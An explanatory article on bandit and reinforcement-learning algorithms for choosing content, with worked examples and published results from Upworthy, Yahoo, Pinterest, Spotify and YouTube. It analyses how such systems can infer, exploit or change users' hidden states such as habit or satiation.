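# Bandit and reinforcement-learning algorithms that choose content, and how they can exploit or change a user's hidden state

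## How does a bandit algorithm choose content?

Feeds, news sites and apps use learning algorithms to decide what each visitor sees. These algorithms try out content, measure the response and show more of whatever scores well. Many are bandit algorithms, which repeatedly pick one of several options, record the reward of that option only, and learn which option gives the highest reward. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to put coins into the others to find the best one.

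The responses a service measures depend on things it never observes, such as a user's mood, fatigue, habits or susceptibility to persuasion. An algorithm can therefore raise its score by exploiting or changing these hidden states, even if nobody intended it to. How likely this is depends on what the algorithm can show, what it records and how far ahead it optimizes.

### Learning while earning

A news site may have several headlines for one story and want the one that draws the most clicks. Upworthy, a US publisher, ran thousands of experiments between 2013 and 2015 to find such headlines. In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) analysed 17,681 of these tests, which covered 77,245 headlines, 277 million showings and 3.7 million clicks. One test was for a story about gas drilling and New York's water supply. The headline "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks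 in 2,675 showings (0.56%). A version that promised readers a way to help in under five minutes got 19 in 2,639 (0.72%), and one that mentioned Yoko Ono got 34 in 2,734 (1.24%).

Each reader saw one headline, so the log doesn't show how that reader would have responded to the other two. Learning which headline gets the most clicks therefore means showing some readers weaker ones, which loses clicks. If all 8,048 readers had seen the Yoko Ono headline and clicked at the same rate as those who did see it, Upworthy would have received about 100 clicks instead of 68.

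The language models of 2024 could not predict the winning headline reliably enough for editors to skip the test. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did no better than a random guess. Their best predictor, a small Llama model that they trained further on Upworthy's results, beat chance but picked the winner only 46.86% of the time, in tests that averaged a little over four headlines.

The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the standard set-up. There are K arms (the options, here headlines) and T rounds (here, visitors). In each round the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward, a number between 0 and 1. For headlines the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Each arm a has a fixed average reward μ(a), which the algorithm has to estimate from its own record. Exploration means picking an arm in order to learn about it although another looks better now, and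 exploitation means picking the arm that looks best. Regret measures what it cost not to know the best arm from the start:

R(T) = M·T − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here M is the average reward of the best arm, aₜ is the arm picked in round t, and the sum runs over all T rounds. If the click rates measured in the New York test were the true rates, the test's regret was about 32 clicks.

Some regret is unavoidable, so designers look for regret that grows more slowly than T, which makes the average loss per visitor shrink toward zero. Even a plain A/B test can achieve this. It shows every headline N times, then gives all remaining traffic to the winner. If N is too small, the test may pick the wrong headline, and if N is too large, it wastes showings on bad ones. With the best choice of N, regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. But someone has to fix N in advance, and the test keeps showing a headline even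 when it is obviously failing. This is a bigger problem for news, as Ye and colleagues point out, because an article is often stale within a day or two and may be out of date before its test ends.

### Epsilon-greedy

The crudest alternative is the greedy rule, which always shows the option with the best record so far. It can keep showing a mediocre option forever. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options whose true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each with a starting estimate of 0.5. If the algorithm starts with the worst option and it succeeds twice, its estimate rises above 0.5 and later settles near 0.7, while the two better options stay at 0.5 and are never shown.

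Epsilon-greedy repairs this with a weighted coin. For each visitor the algorithm does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, say 0.05, it shows a headline picked at random.
2. Otherwise it shows the headline with the highest click rate so far.
3. It records the result and updates that headline's average.

Every headline keeps getting some traffic, so every estimate ends up close to the true value. If ε shrinks at the right pace, regret grows at the same rate as in the best-planned A/B test, without anyone having to know the number of visitors beforehand.

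The weakness of epsilon-greedy is that it divides its random showings equally among all options, however poor. Russo and colleagues give the example of one option with 600 successes in 1,000 tries, a second with 400 in 1,000, and a new one with 2 in 5. Epsilon-greedy tests the second and third equally often, even though the second has practically no chance of being the best and the third might well be. It wastes more showings as the number of poor options rises.

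### Upper confidence bounds

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods direct exploration to where the uncertainty is. They score each arm by the highest average reward that its record still makes plausible, and pick the arm with the top score. In the original version of the best-known method, UCB1, the score (or index) of an arm is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the algorithm has picked this arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It falls as an arm collects showings and creeps up while the arm sits idle.

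Take three headlines after 370 visitors, so that 2 ln t is about 11.83:

| Headline | Clicks / showings | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 / 300 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 9 / 60 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| C | 1 / 10 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

A greedy rule would show B, but UCB1 shows C, which has been tested least. If C's click rate stays at 10%, its index will drop below B's after about 40 more showings, and UCB1 will then show B.

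The argument for why this works is short. With high probability, every arm's true average lies within its bonus of the observed average. When that holds, the best arm's index is at least M. The algorithm picks some other arm a only if a's index is at least as high, and a's index can exceed μ(a) by at most twice the bonus. So the gap between M and μ(a) is at most 2√(2 ln T / n), which rearranges to

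n ≤ 8 ln T / gap²

An arm that is clearly worse soon stops getting traffic. For fixed gaps, total regret then grows only with the logarithm of T, a large improvement on the A/B test.

Textbook UCB1 explores too much when choosing headlines because its formula allows for any reward between 0 and 1, while headline click rates differ by fractions of a percentage point. At the end of the New York test, with about 2,700 showings per headline, the UCB1 bonus would still have been about 0.08, roughly twelve times the gap between the best and worst headlines' click rates. The algorithm would have kept showing all three almost evenly. Engineers therefore tune the size of the bonus on past data.

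### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by chance, in proportion to how likely each arm is to be the best. It keeps a probability curve for each headline, which describes how plausible each possible click rate is given the record so far. For clicks the convenient choice is the beta distribution, which two numbers describe completely. A headline starts at Beta(1, 1), a flat line, meaning that every click rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each click adds 1 to the first number and each showing without a click adds 1 to the second. For each visitor, the algorithm then

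1. draws one random click rate from each headline's curve,
2. shows the headline with the highest draw, and
3. updates that headline's curve with the result.

A headline that has been shown many times has a narrow curve, so its draws fall close to its average. A new headline has a wide curve, so it occasionally gets a draw high enough to be shown.

In the example of 600 in 1,000, 400 in 1,000 and 2 in 5, Russo and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling picks the three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The third option still gets nearly a fifth of the traffic because it has barely been tested. For headlines A, B and C above, the curves are Beta(31, 271), Beta(10, 52) and Beta(2, 10). Headline A would win the draw only a few times in a hundred, and B or C would win the rest.

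The method began in 1933 as a way to allocate patients in clinical trials, and academics largely ignored it for most of the next eighty years. Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe have since used it.

UCB1 and Thompson sampling, in the forms above, start with no information about the options, which is a disadvantage when traffic is low. Ye and colleagues supplied some at the start by treating a language model's prediction as earlier data. A predicted click rate of 1% can be entered as 1 click in 100 showings, or as 10 in 1,000 if the designer trusts the model more. In simulations on the Upworthy data with little traffic, this method earned 8–9% more clicks than test-then-commit, the ordinary A/B procedure, and 6–7% more than plain UCB. With more traffic, the advantages fell to 4–5% and 2–3%. These figures imply that plain UCB earned only about 2% more clicks than test-then-commit,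 so a bandit algorithm's advantage over a fixed test can be modest on real headlines.

### Choosing for a particular reader

The bandits described so far assume that one headline is best for everybody. A contextual bandit also uses the context, which is information about the user and the moment, such as location, device, hour of the day and past reading. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system knows to what it shows. Regret now compares each choice with the best arm for that context.

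The method that made contextual bandits popular for content is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed at Yahoo. Their illustration has aged: a male teenager is likelier to read about iPods than about retirement plans. LinUCB turns the context into a list of numbers x and assumes that the expected reward of article a is a weighted sum of them:

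expected reward = xᵀθₐ

Here θₐ is a list of unknown weights, one per number in x, and each article has its own list. For every article the algorithm stores two objects. The matrix Aₐ, which starts as the identity matrix, accumulates which kinds of reader have seen the article. The vector bₐ, which starts at zero, accumulates which kinds of reader clicked. The estimated weights are θ̂ₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ, an ordinary regression with a slight pull toward zero. For each visitor LinUCB shows the article with the highest value of

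xᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

and after observing the reward r it updates the article it showed:

Aₐ ← Aₐ + xxᵀ and bₐ ← bₐ + r·x

The first term of the score is the predicted click rate for this reader. The second is the uncertainty bonus again, scaled by α, which now depends on the reader's context. Suppose the context is (1, 0) for a teenager and (0, 1) for an adult, and an article has been shown 200 times to teenagers, with 20 clicks, and never to adults. Its score for the next teenager is 20/201 + α/√201, or about 0.10 + 0.07α. Its score for the next adult is 0 + α. The bonus is much larger for the adult because LinUCB has no data on how adults respond to the article. If every reader had the same context, x = 1, the bonus after n showings would be α/√(n+1), and the method would be close to ordinary UCB.

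The paper also has a second version of LinUCB, in which articles share some of their weights. A click on one political story then raises the estimates for other political stories, which helps when most articles are new.

### The Yahoo experiment

Li and colleagues tested their algorithms on data from the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one article from a pool that human editors kept refreshing. For a random sample of visits in May 2009, Yahoo filled the highlighted spot with an article picked at random. The researchers tuned their algorithms on 4.7 million of these events from 1 May and compared them on about 36 million from 3–9 May. They had more than a thousand raw facts about each user, including sex, age band, location and reading history on Yahoo. They reduced these to six numbers, a constant and five scores for how closely the user matched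 each of five groups of users with similar tastes.

The researchers ran the algorithms on the log of recorded visits instead of live traffic. For each visit, the algorithm chose an article. If its choice matched the article the visitor had received, the event counted and the algorithm learned from it; if not, the researchers skipped the event. Because the recorded articles had been chosen at random, the matching events are a fair sample of what the algorithm would have met in live use, provided that visits are independent of one another.

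Yahoo kept its click rates secret, so the results are multiples of the click rate from choosing content at random. They cover only the main part of the traffic, where the site shows the content it currently estimates is best, and exclude the separate part used for exploration.

| Method | All data | 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no context | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| UCB, no context | 1.594 | 1.354 |
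| Epsilon-greedy, separate model per article | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, separate model per article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| Epsilon-greedy, some shared weights | 1.739 | 1.342 |
| LinUCB, some shared weights | 1.730 | 1.482 |

LinUCB received 12.5% more clicks than epsilon-greedy without context (1.795 against 1.596). Most of that gain came from using information about the reader, since epsilon-greedy with the same information already gained 10.8%. LinUCB's exploration method therefore added little when data were plentiful, but it mattered much more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, LinUCB with shared weights gained 20.1%, while its epsilon-greedy counterpart gained 8.8%.

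Researchers have since replaced the weighted sum with kernels and neural networks, which can capture more complicated tastes. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Loh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with Thompson sampling for cases where the rewards drift over time, as ski sales do with the seasons. It reports 12.4% more clicks than competing algorithms on a Microsoft news dataset. Researchers still use LinUCB as a baseline and as a component of new algorithms. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (Zhu, An and Ji, 2026) does both in tests on film, music and shopping data.

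### Scoring a policy on old data

Replay estimates how well a new policy would perform, using only logs from an old one. A live trial uses traffic and may annoy users, but the logs contain results only for what the old policy showed. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) call this the logs' "partial-label" nature in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. The common workaround was to simulate users, but errors in the simulator then carry over into the evaluation.

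Replay in its simple form needs logs in which every option was equally likely. A more general method, inverse propensity weighting, works with unequal probabilities as long as the system recorded them. Let p be the probability with which the old policy showed item a in context x, and let π(a|x) be the probability with which the new policy would show it. The estimated value of the new policy is the average, over all logged events, of

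reward × π(a|x) / p

Suppose the old policy showed headline A with probability 0.8 and headline B with probability 0.2. In 1,000 visits, A got 40 clicks from 800 showings and B got 20 from 200, for an overall click rate of 6%. To estimate the click rate of a policy that always shows B, we give events with A a weight of 0 and events with B a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is 20 × 5 / 1,000 = 10%, which matches B's click rate. For a policy that shows each headline half the time, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. The estimate is (40 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 7.5%, halfway between A's 5% and B's 10%.

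If the old policy rarely showed an item that the new policy would show often, each logged showing of that item gets a large weight to make up for the rarity. This can make the estimate unreliable, because if the old policy showed B once in a thousand visits, a single click on B would count as a thousand. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. If the old policy never showed B, weighting can't help. A company that wants to judge new policies from its logs therefore has to keep randomising some of what it shows real users.

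Weighting corrects for which items people saw, one visit at a time. It can't show how the same people would have behaved after months under a different policy, because the logs don't contain that behavior.

### Pinterest and Spotify

In current systems, the arms are often settings of the recommendation system. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on the home feed of Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins. For each request, Pinterest retrieves around 2,000 candidate Pins. A model predicts several outcomes for each Pin, and a formula ranks the Pins by adding up these predictions with fixed weights. Staff used to set the weights by hand, through experiments that could take months, and the same weights applied to everyone.

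For each request, the new system sets the two weights that together account for almost 90% of the ranking score. One weight is on saves (the user stores a Pin on a board), and the other is on views of Pins in a related-Pin context. Each weight has seven possible values, so there are 49 arms. The context includes a profile of the user, the user's recent actions, the device and the time. On 1.25% of requests, the system picks one of the 49 arms at random, purely to gather data.

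Pinterest's team calls this reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning a policy that maximises reward summed over many steps, when each action can affect later ones. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this one's. The team set γ to 0, so only the current request counts and the system is in effect a contextual bandit. With a γ above 0, the system would also credit today's choice for what the user does later. Such planning behaves quite differently when users have states the system cannot observe.

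The team trained its model on 14 days of the random traffic and scored candidate policies on another 7 days, using Yahoo's matching method. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much related-Pin views count relative to saves. The team then tested three values of this parameter in a two-week live trial, each on 1% of home-feed traffic. All changes are relative to the hand-set weights, and a successful session has at least one key positive action.

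| Dial | Saves, predicted / measured | Related-Pin views, predicted / measured | Successful sessions, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% / +2.26% | −0.30% / −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% / +1.35% | +0.41% / −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% / +0.66% | +1.18% / +0.30% | +0.13% |

Zhou and colleagues stress the correlation between predicted and measured effects, 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related-Pin views, but this is weak evidence because each correlation rests on only three points. The predictions from the logs ranked the three settings correctly but were much less accurate about the size of the effects. A predicted gain of 1.18% turned out to be 0.30%, and one prediction was in the wrong direction. The evidence for personalisation is stronger. When the team gave everyone the average of the weights the bandit had picked, saves fell by 0.24%, whereas the bandit raised them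 by 0.12%. So the gain came from fitting the weights to the request.

Spotify uses a bandit to calibrate its Home page, which means matching the mix of music and podcasts to the user. Earlier calibration methods copied the mix from the user's listening history. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) let the bandit choose from a fixed set of mixes (its arms) based on the user, the device, the hour and the day of the week. The reward is 1 if the user streams anything from the page. The system explores 1.5% of the time. When it explored with random mixes, many pages strayed too far from users' tastes, so the team chose experimental mixes close to each user's usual one.

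In a live test, the system raised the share of podcast recommendations that led to a stream by 36.6% compared with calibration on the past 90 days of listening. It raised the share for all recommendations by 3.93% and total minutes streamed on Spotify by 1.28%. The system has been in service since March 2025.

### Who picks the reward

UCB1, Thompson sampling and LinUCB maximise whatever number they receive as the reward after each choice. None of them checks whether that number is a sensible one to maximise, because people decide that before the learning starts.

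The reward for web content is normally a click, whereas in medical trials, the original use of these methods, it is a health outcome. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes a numerical reward as only a crude approximation of user satisfaction with search results. Although Pinterest's logs are more detailed, its system gets a reward of 1 for any request with at least one save, so a request with 200 saves counts the same as a request with two. The team chose this reward to keep rare bursts of activity from distorting the learning. It lists the lost information among the system's limitations, along with the neglect of future engagement and retention. Feijer and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward captures short-term engagement, and leave long-term satisfaction to future work.

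Designers usually choose a reward that is easy to measure, because a bandit needs a result soon after every pick, and in enormous numbers. Clicks, saves and streams arrive within minutes and are easy to record. To find out whether people were glad a month later of what they had seen, a company would have to ask them, and few would answer. The measures that are easy to collect may or may not reflect how well users are served.

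## What changes when the user has a hidden state and the system plans ahead?

The bandits at Yahoo, Pinterest and Spotify make one choice at a time. Their rewards don't include what a user does next week, and they treat two users with the same recorded context as the same user. Other models drop one or both of these simplifications. Some give the user a hidden state, such as a mood or a habit, and some plan ahead, choosing what to show now partly for the sake of later rewards.

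### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action can affect the situation the system faces next. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, spell out its parts for a media service:

- The states are the situations the system can tell apart. A state usually summarises recent behaviour, for example how often the user clicked on each category in the last hour, six hours and day.
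- The actions are the items, or bundles of items, that the system can recommend.
- The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.
- The reward is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks or likes.
- The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

The system looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

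where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a click ten steps away counts about 0.35 as much as a click now. With γ = 0 only r₀ is left, and the MDP shrinks to a contextual bandit.

Bandit theory normally ignores future rewards because it assumes that the next context is independent of the system's actions, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) explains. Setting γ to 0 doesn't make that assumption true. Zhou and colleagues justify setting γ to 0 for Pinterest partly by arguing that a choice of ranking weights affects only the current request. But their context includes the user's most recent actions, so a Pin that someone saves today is part of the context tomorrow. The bandit's choices therefore do influence later states, but the training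 ignores this.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption fails when the recorded state leaves out something important. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of Alice and Bob, two students with new accounts on a media platform. Both have been shown the same three articles about student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for the two students, yet Alice is more likely to click if the next article is about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the recorded state would easily remove this problem.

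In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the system can't observe the user's state directly. It receives only observations, such as clicks, whose probabilities depend on that state. The system keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every response. It can then plan as if the belief were the state.

A system can infer a user's hidden state, act on it, or change it. In the example, the system might infer from further clicks that Alice follows politics, and act on this by showing her more political content. Changing the state would mean turning Bob into someone who follows politics. Inferring the state and acting on it can raise the very next reward, while changing it raises reward only later, if at all.

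### A user with two states

Suppose an app can show either an article or a sensational clip, and that each user is either calm or hooked. The chances of a click are:

| | Calm user | Hooked user |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Clip | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The app can't see which kind of user it has, but 10% of users are hooked. For a new user, the expected rewards are

article: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48

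clip: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44

A myopic system, which maximises only the immediate reward, therefore shows the article. Now suppose that the user happened to get a clip, perhaps through random exploration, and clicked on it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user is hooked becomes

0.1 × 0.8 / 0.44 = 0.18

With this new belief, the article has an expected reward of 0.464 and the clip 0.473. A single click has reversed the choice, because the clip has the higher expected reward once the probability of "hooked" exceeds one in six.

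The reversal can happen without exploration. A hooked user ignores an article 70% of the time and a calm user 50% of the time, so an ignored article is also evidence that the user is hooked. One ignored article raises that probability from 10% to 13%, and a second raises it to 18%, which is again enough for the system to switch to clips.

The system can act on a user's hidden state in this way without Bayes' rule, a concept of being hooked, or any planning. If 10,000 new users see a clip, about 4,400 will click, of whom 3,600 are calm and 800 are hooked. If these 4,400 users then see another clip, about 2,080 will click, compared with about 2,040 if they see an article. Given enough data, an ordinary contextual bandit whose context includes "clicked on a clip last time" will learn this difference and show them clips.

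Most of the people it now shows clips to are calm (82% of those who clicked), and they would have clicked on articles more often. The switch raises total clicks only because the hooked minority responds so strongly.

Planning gives the system a reason to find out who is hooked. Suppose the state never changes, and the system shows every new user one clip as a test, then keeps to whichever option looks better for that user. The test loses 0.04 clicks on average, because the clip earns 0.44 and an article would have earned 0.48. The system can then switch to clips for the 44% of users who click, which gains about 0.009 clicks per later visit for each of them, or 0.004 averaged over everyone. Compared with always showing articles, the test makes up its loss after ten later visits. With discounting, it is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.91. A system with γ = 0 would run the test only as part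 of its random exploration, while one with a high γ would show people a sensational clip to learn from their reaction.

### Latent bandits

Several bandit models explicitly give the user a hidden state. The simplest is the latent bandit, in which the state is unknown but stays fixed for the session or for as long as the system deals with the user. In *Latent Bandits Revisited*, Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020) note that large services already have plenty of old data, which the services can use to learn offline what the possible states are and how well each item does in each. When a new user arrives, the system only has to work out which state applies.

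Hong and colleagues adapt Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds to this task. The Thompson version samples a state from its current belief about the user and shows the best item for that state. In the example above, it would show a clip to 10% of new users. If a user clicked on that clip, it would show them another with a probability of 18%.

The confidence-bound version keeps a list of all states that the user's record has not yet ruled out, then picks the item with the highest expected reward in any of those states. For a new user, that is the sensational clip, which has an expected reward of 0.8 if the user is hooked. This version would therefore show every new user the clip first and keep showing clips until the results were too poor to fit a hooked user. The published test for ruling out a state is so cautious that, in a run of 100 visits, a typical calm user would get clips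 on roughly 40 of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that confidence-bound methods tend to be too conservative in practice and that Thompson sampling usually does better.

A latent bandit can learn faster than an ordinary one. For an ordinary bandit with K unrelated items, worst-case regret over n visits grows at least as fast as √(Kn). Hong and colleagues prove that, with a correct offline model and S states, a latent bandit's regret grows no faster than √(Sn log n). This bound doesn't depend on the number of items, so a service with a million items and a few dozen types of user needs to distinguish only the types.

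The drawback is that the method depends on the offline model. If the model's predicted rewards can be wrong by ε, the upper limit on regret over n visits grows by 2εn, so the system may lose some reward at every visit for as long as it runs. Hong and colleagues therefore built another version of Thompson sampling that also draws the model at random from a range of plausible ones.

They tested these methods on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, using 1,353 users and 1,124 films. An algorithm sorted the users into five clusters by taste, which served as the hidden states, and nobody had to describe what the users in each cluster had in common. In each round the system chose one of 20 films, and a model fitted to held-out ratings supplied the user's response. The latent bandits adapted to new users faster than LinUCB. The version that allowed for errors in the model ended with the highest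 ratings, and it did much better than the plain Thompson version among the worst-served 10% of users.

Real users may not fall into a handful of types. *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Contextual Bandits* (2024) replaces the types with a short list of hidden numbers that affect the reward linearly. It uses past data to estimate which directions of variation matter.

### Users who get bored

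In a latent bandit the state stays put. Satiation is a state that moves with every recommendation, since people tire of a song that they hear again and again and enjoy it more after a break. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give every item its own satiation level, which starts at zero and follows the rule

satiation now = ρ × (satiation before + 1 if the item was just shown) + noise

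reward = b − λ × satiation

Here b is the enjoyment of a fresh item, λ is how strongly satiation reduces that enjoyment, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how slowly satiation fades.

Suppose there are two songs and time for three plays, with ρ = 0.5, λ = 1 and no noise. Song X is worth 1.75 when fresh, and song Y is worth 1. A greedy system plays X for 1.75, then X again for 1.25, since that still beats Y. X is then worth 1, the same as Y, so the total is 4 whichever song comes third. A system that plans ahead plays the less valuable Y second so that X can recover. It then plays X again, earning 1.75, 1 and 1.5 for a total of 4.25.

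Planning isn't always necessary. Liu and colleagues prove that if all items have the same b, λ and ρ, and there is no noise, the greedy rule is optimal. It plays the items in rotation and doesn't require knowing b, λ or ρ. When the items differ, finding the best sequence takes much more computation, so Liu and colleagues plan a limited number of steps at a time. When satiation also varies at random, the system can no longer calculate it from the history, and the problem becomes a POMDP. Their algorithm for this case first plays each item repeatedly to estimate how quickly enjoyment falls and recovers, then plans with those estimates.

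### Users who leave

A dissatisfied user may also quit for good. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) study this in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*. In their model, the user leaves with some probability after any round without a click, and otherwise stays for another round. The system collects clicks until the user leaves.

Even if all users are alike, the best category need not be the one with the highest click rate. If P is the chance of a click and Λ the chance that someone who didn't click leaves, the expected number of clicks per user is

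P / (Λ(1 − P))

Suppose category A has a click rate of 0.6, but half of the users who don't click leave for good. Showing A yields an average of 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 3 clicks per user. Category B has a click rate of 0.5, but only a fifth of the users who don't click leave, so it yields 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 5. An ordinary bandit would still settle on A because its click rate is higher.

With hidden types of user, the belief matters too. Ben-Porat and colleagues work through a case in which users leave the first time they don't click:

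| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Category 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Category 2 is the better first recommendation, with an average click rate of 0.394 against 0.368 for category 1. But type x users are slightly more likely to click on it, so the longer a user stays and keeps clicking, the more probable type x becomes. Six clicks raise its probability from 40% to about 44%. The optimal policy recommends category 2 for the first six rounds, then category 1 for as long as the user stays.

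In this example, the optimal policy gets about 0.017 more clicks per user than always showing category 1, but only one or two more clicks per 100,000 users than always showing category 2. This tiny gain matters less than the proof that no fixed choice is optimal. In other cases, planning adds nothing. If each type clicks most on a different category, and each category gets most of its clicks from a different type, the best policy is to pick one category and always show it.

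In the model, staying counts as a sign of satisfaction, although a hooked user would also stay. Ben-Porat and colleagues remark that counting clicks as the user's own benefit would lead to the same mathematics.

### YouTube's early systems

Finding the best policy for a POMDP usually takes too much computation, so large services instead compress the user's history into a list of numbers, treat that list as the state, and solve an ordinary MDP. Two YouTube systems established this approach.

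Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe the first one in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. It was one of several programs that proposed videos to a separate ranking model. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, according to the reward that followed them. The system worked in three steps:

1. A neural network read the sequence of the user's past videos, with details such as device and time, and updated a vector after each one. This vector was the state. Chen and colleagues call it their belief about the user.
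2. The policy turned the vector into a probability for each of millions of videos.
3. For each recommendation in the logs, training raised the video's probability in proportion to the reward that followed over the next 4 to 10 hours. The reward combined several kinds of user activity, and a video that nobody clicked on earned zero.

The logs came from older policies, so Chen and colleagues applied inverse propensity weights, π/β, as with bandit logs. They had to estimate β, the older policies' probabilities, and they capped the weights at about 20. When a system plans ahead, a full correction must also account for the new policy leading users into different states. The training counted rewards received hours later, but the team left out this second part of the correction because it made the estimates too unstable, and accepted a small bias in return.

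The team improved the system in stages and tested each stage on live traffic. Training on data from randomised recommendations raised viewing time by 0.07%. Adding the π/β weights left viewing time unchanged but raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%. Correcting for the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these figures can't be added up, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test. They also don't measure the benefit of planning. In every test, the old and new versions used the same reward over the same number of hours, so the gains came from learning better from logs.

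The second system, SlateQ, did face a myopic rival. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, estimated the long-term value of each video, meaning the engagement from watching it plus the discounted engagement expected afterwards. YouTube's home page shows a slate of videos, and there are far too many possible slates to learn a value for each. SlateQ gets around this by assuming that what happens next depends only on the video the user picks. The value of a slate is then the sum, over its videos, of

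probability that the user picks the video × long-term value of the video

Suppose users pick video A 30% of the time, watch it for 5 minutes, and then leave. They pick video B 20% of the time, watch it for 5 minutes, and then watch other videos for 10 more minutes. A myopic system ranks A higher because it yields 1.5 expected minutes, compared with 1 for B. If the system also counts later minutes in full, B yields 3 expected minutes and ranks higher.

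SlateQ's state included demographics, declared interests, the time of day and a summary of past recommendations and responses. Ie and colleagues describe this summary as a way to capture some of the user's hidden state in a POMDP. The reward was engagement, and in a live experiment on YouTube's home page, SlateQ's recommendations produced significantly more of it than myopic ones.

### Planning within a session

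Many of the newer systems plan across a single session. Matveev and colleagues at VK, a Russian social media company, trained a music recommender whose state is the user's full history, including tracks the user searched for. Each track earns a reward of 1 if the user likes it, plus 0.1 times the fraction the user heard, so one like is worth ten complete listens. They set the discount factor γ to 0.9. On a large public dataset, their system had a higher estimated reward per session than models trained to predict the next track. The estimates rely partly on a second model that simulates users' responses, and the team did not run a live test.

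*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) divides the work between two models. A language model uses the categories the user has seen and the user's responses to pick the categories to show next, avoiding those the user has seen too much of. An RL policy then picks items within those categories, using the user's history of items and responses as its state. The system outperformed other RL methods, but only with simulated users. The "long-term satisfaction" in the title is the sum of signals such as clicks or ratings over a simulated session.

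A system described as RL may not plan ahead at all. Pinterest's bandit for ranking weights, for example, sets the discount factor γ to 0, so it ignores future rewards. Matveev and colleagues argue that RL training in OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed recommenders, mainly aligns them with an existing ranking model's scores and doesn't optimise long-term reward.

### Rewards that stand in for retention

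Companies care whether users are still there months later. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest write this goal as an MDP. The state is everything on record about the user, the action is a Pin, and the reward is 1 if the user comes back within a set period and 0 otherwise. The team doesn't optimise this goal directly because return visits are rare compared with clicks, they happen late, and it is hard to tell which of hundreds of Pins brought someone back.

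Instead, the team looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later visits. They took people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. The team trained a model to predict who would become active in this way from what they did on a single day between the two periods. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, the model ranked the one who did higher 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

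The best predictors of users returning were saving Pins, exploring several categories in depth, and following chains of related Pins, which the company calls a "rabbit hole". Glancing at many different categories predicted fewer returns once the team controlled for how many Pins people had been shown, though it had seemed to predict more returns before that adjustment.

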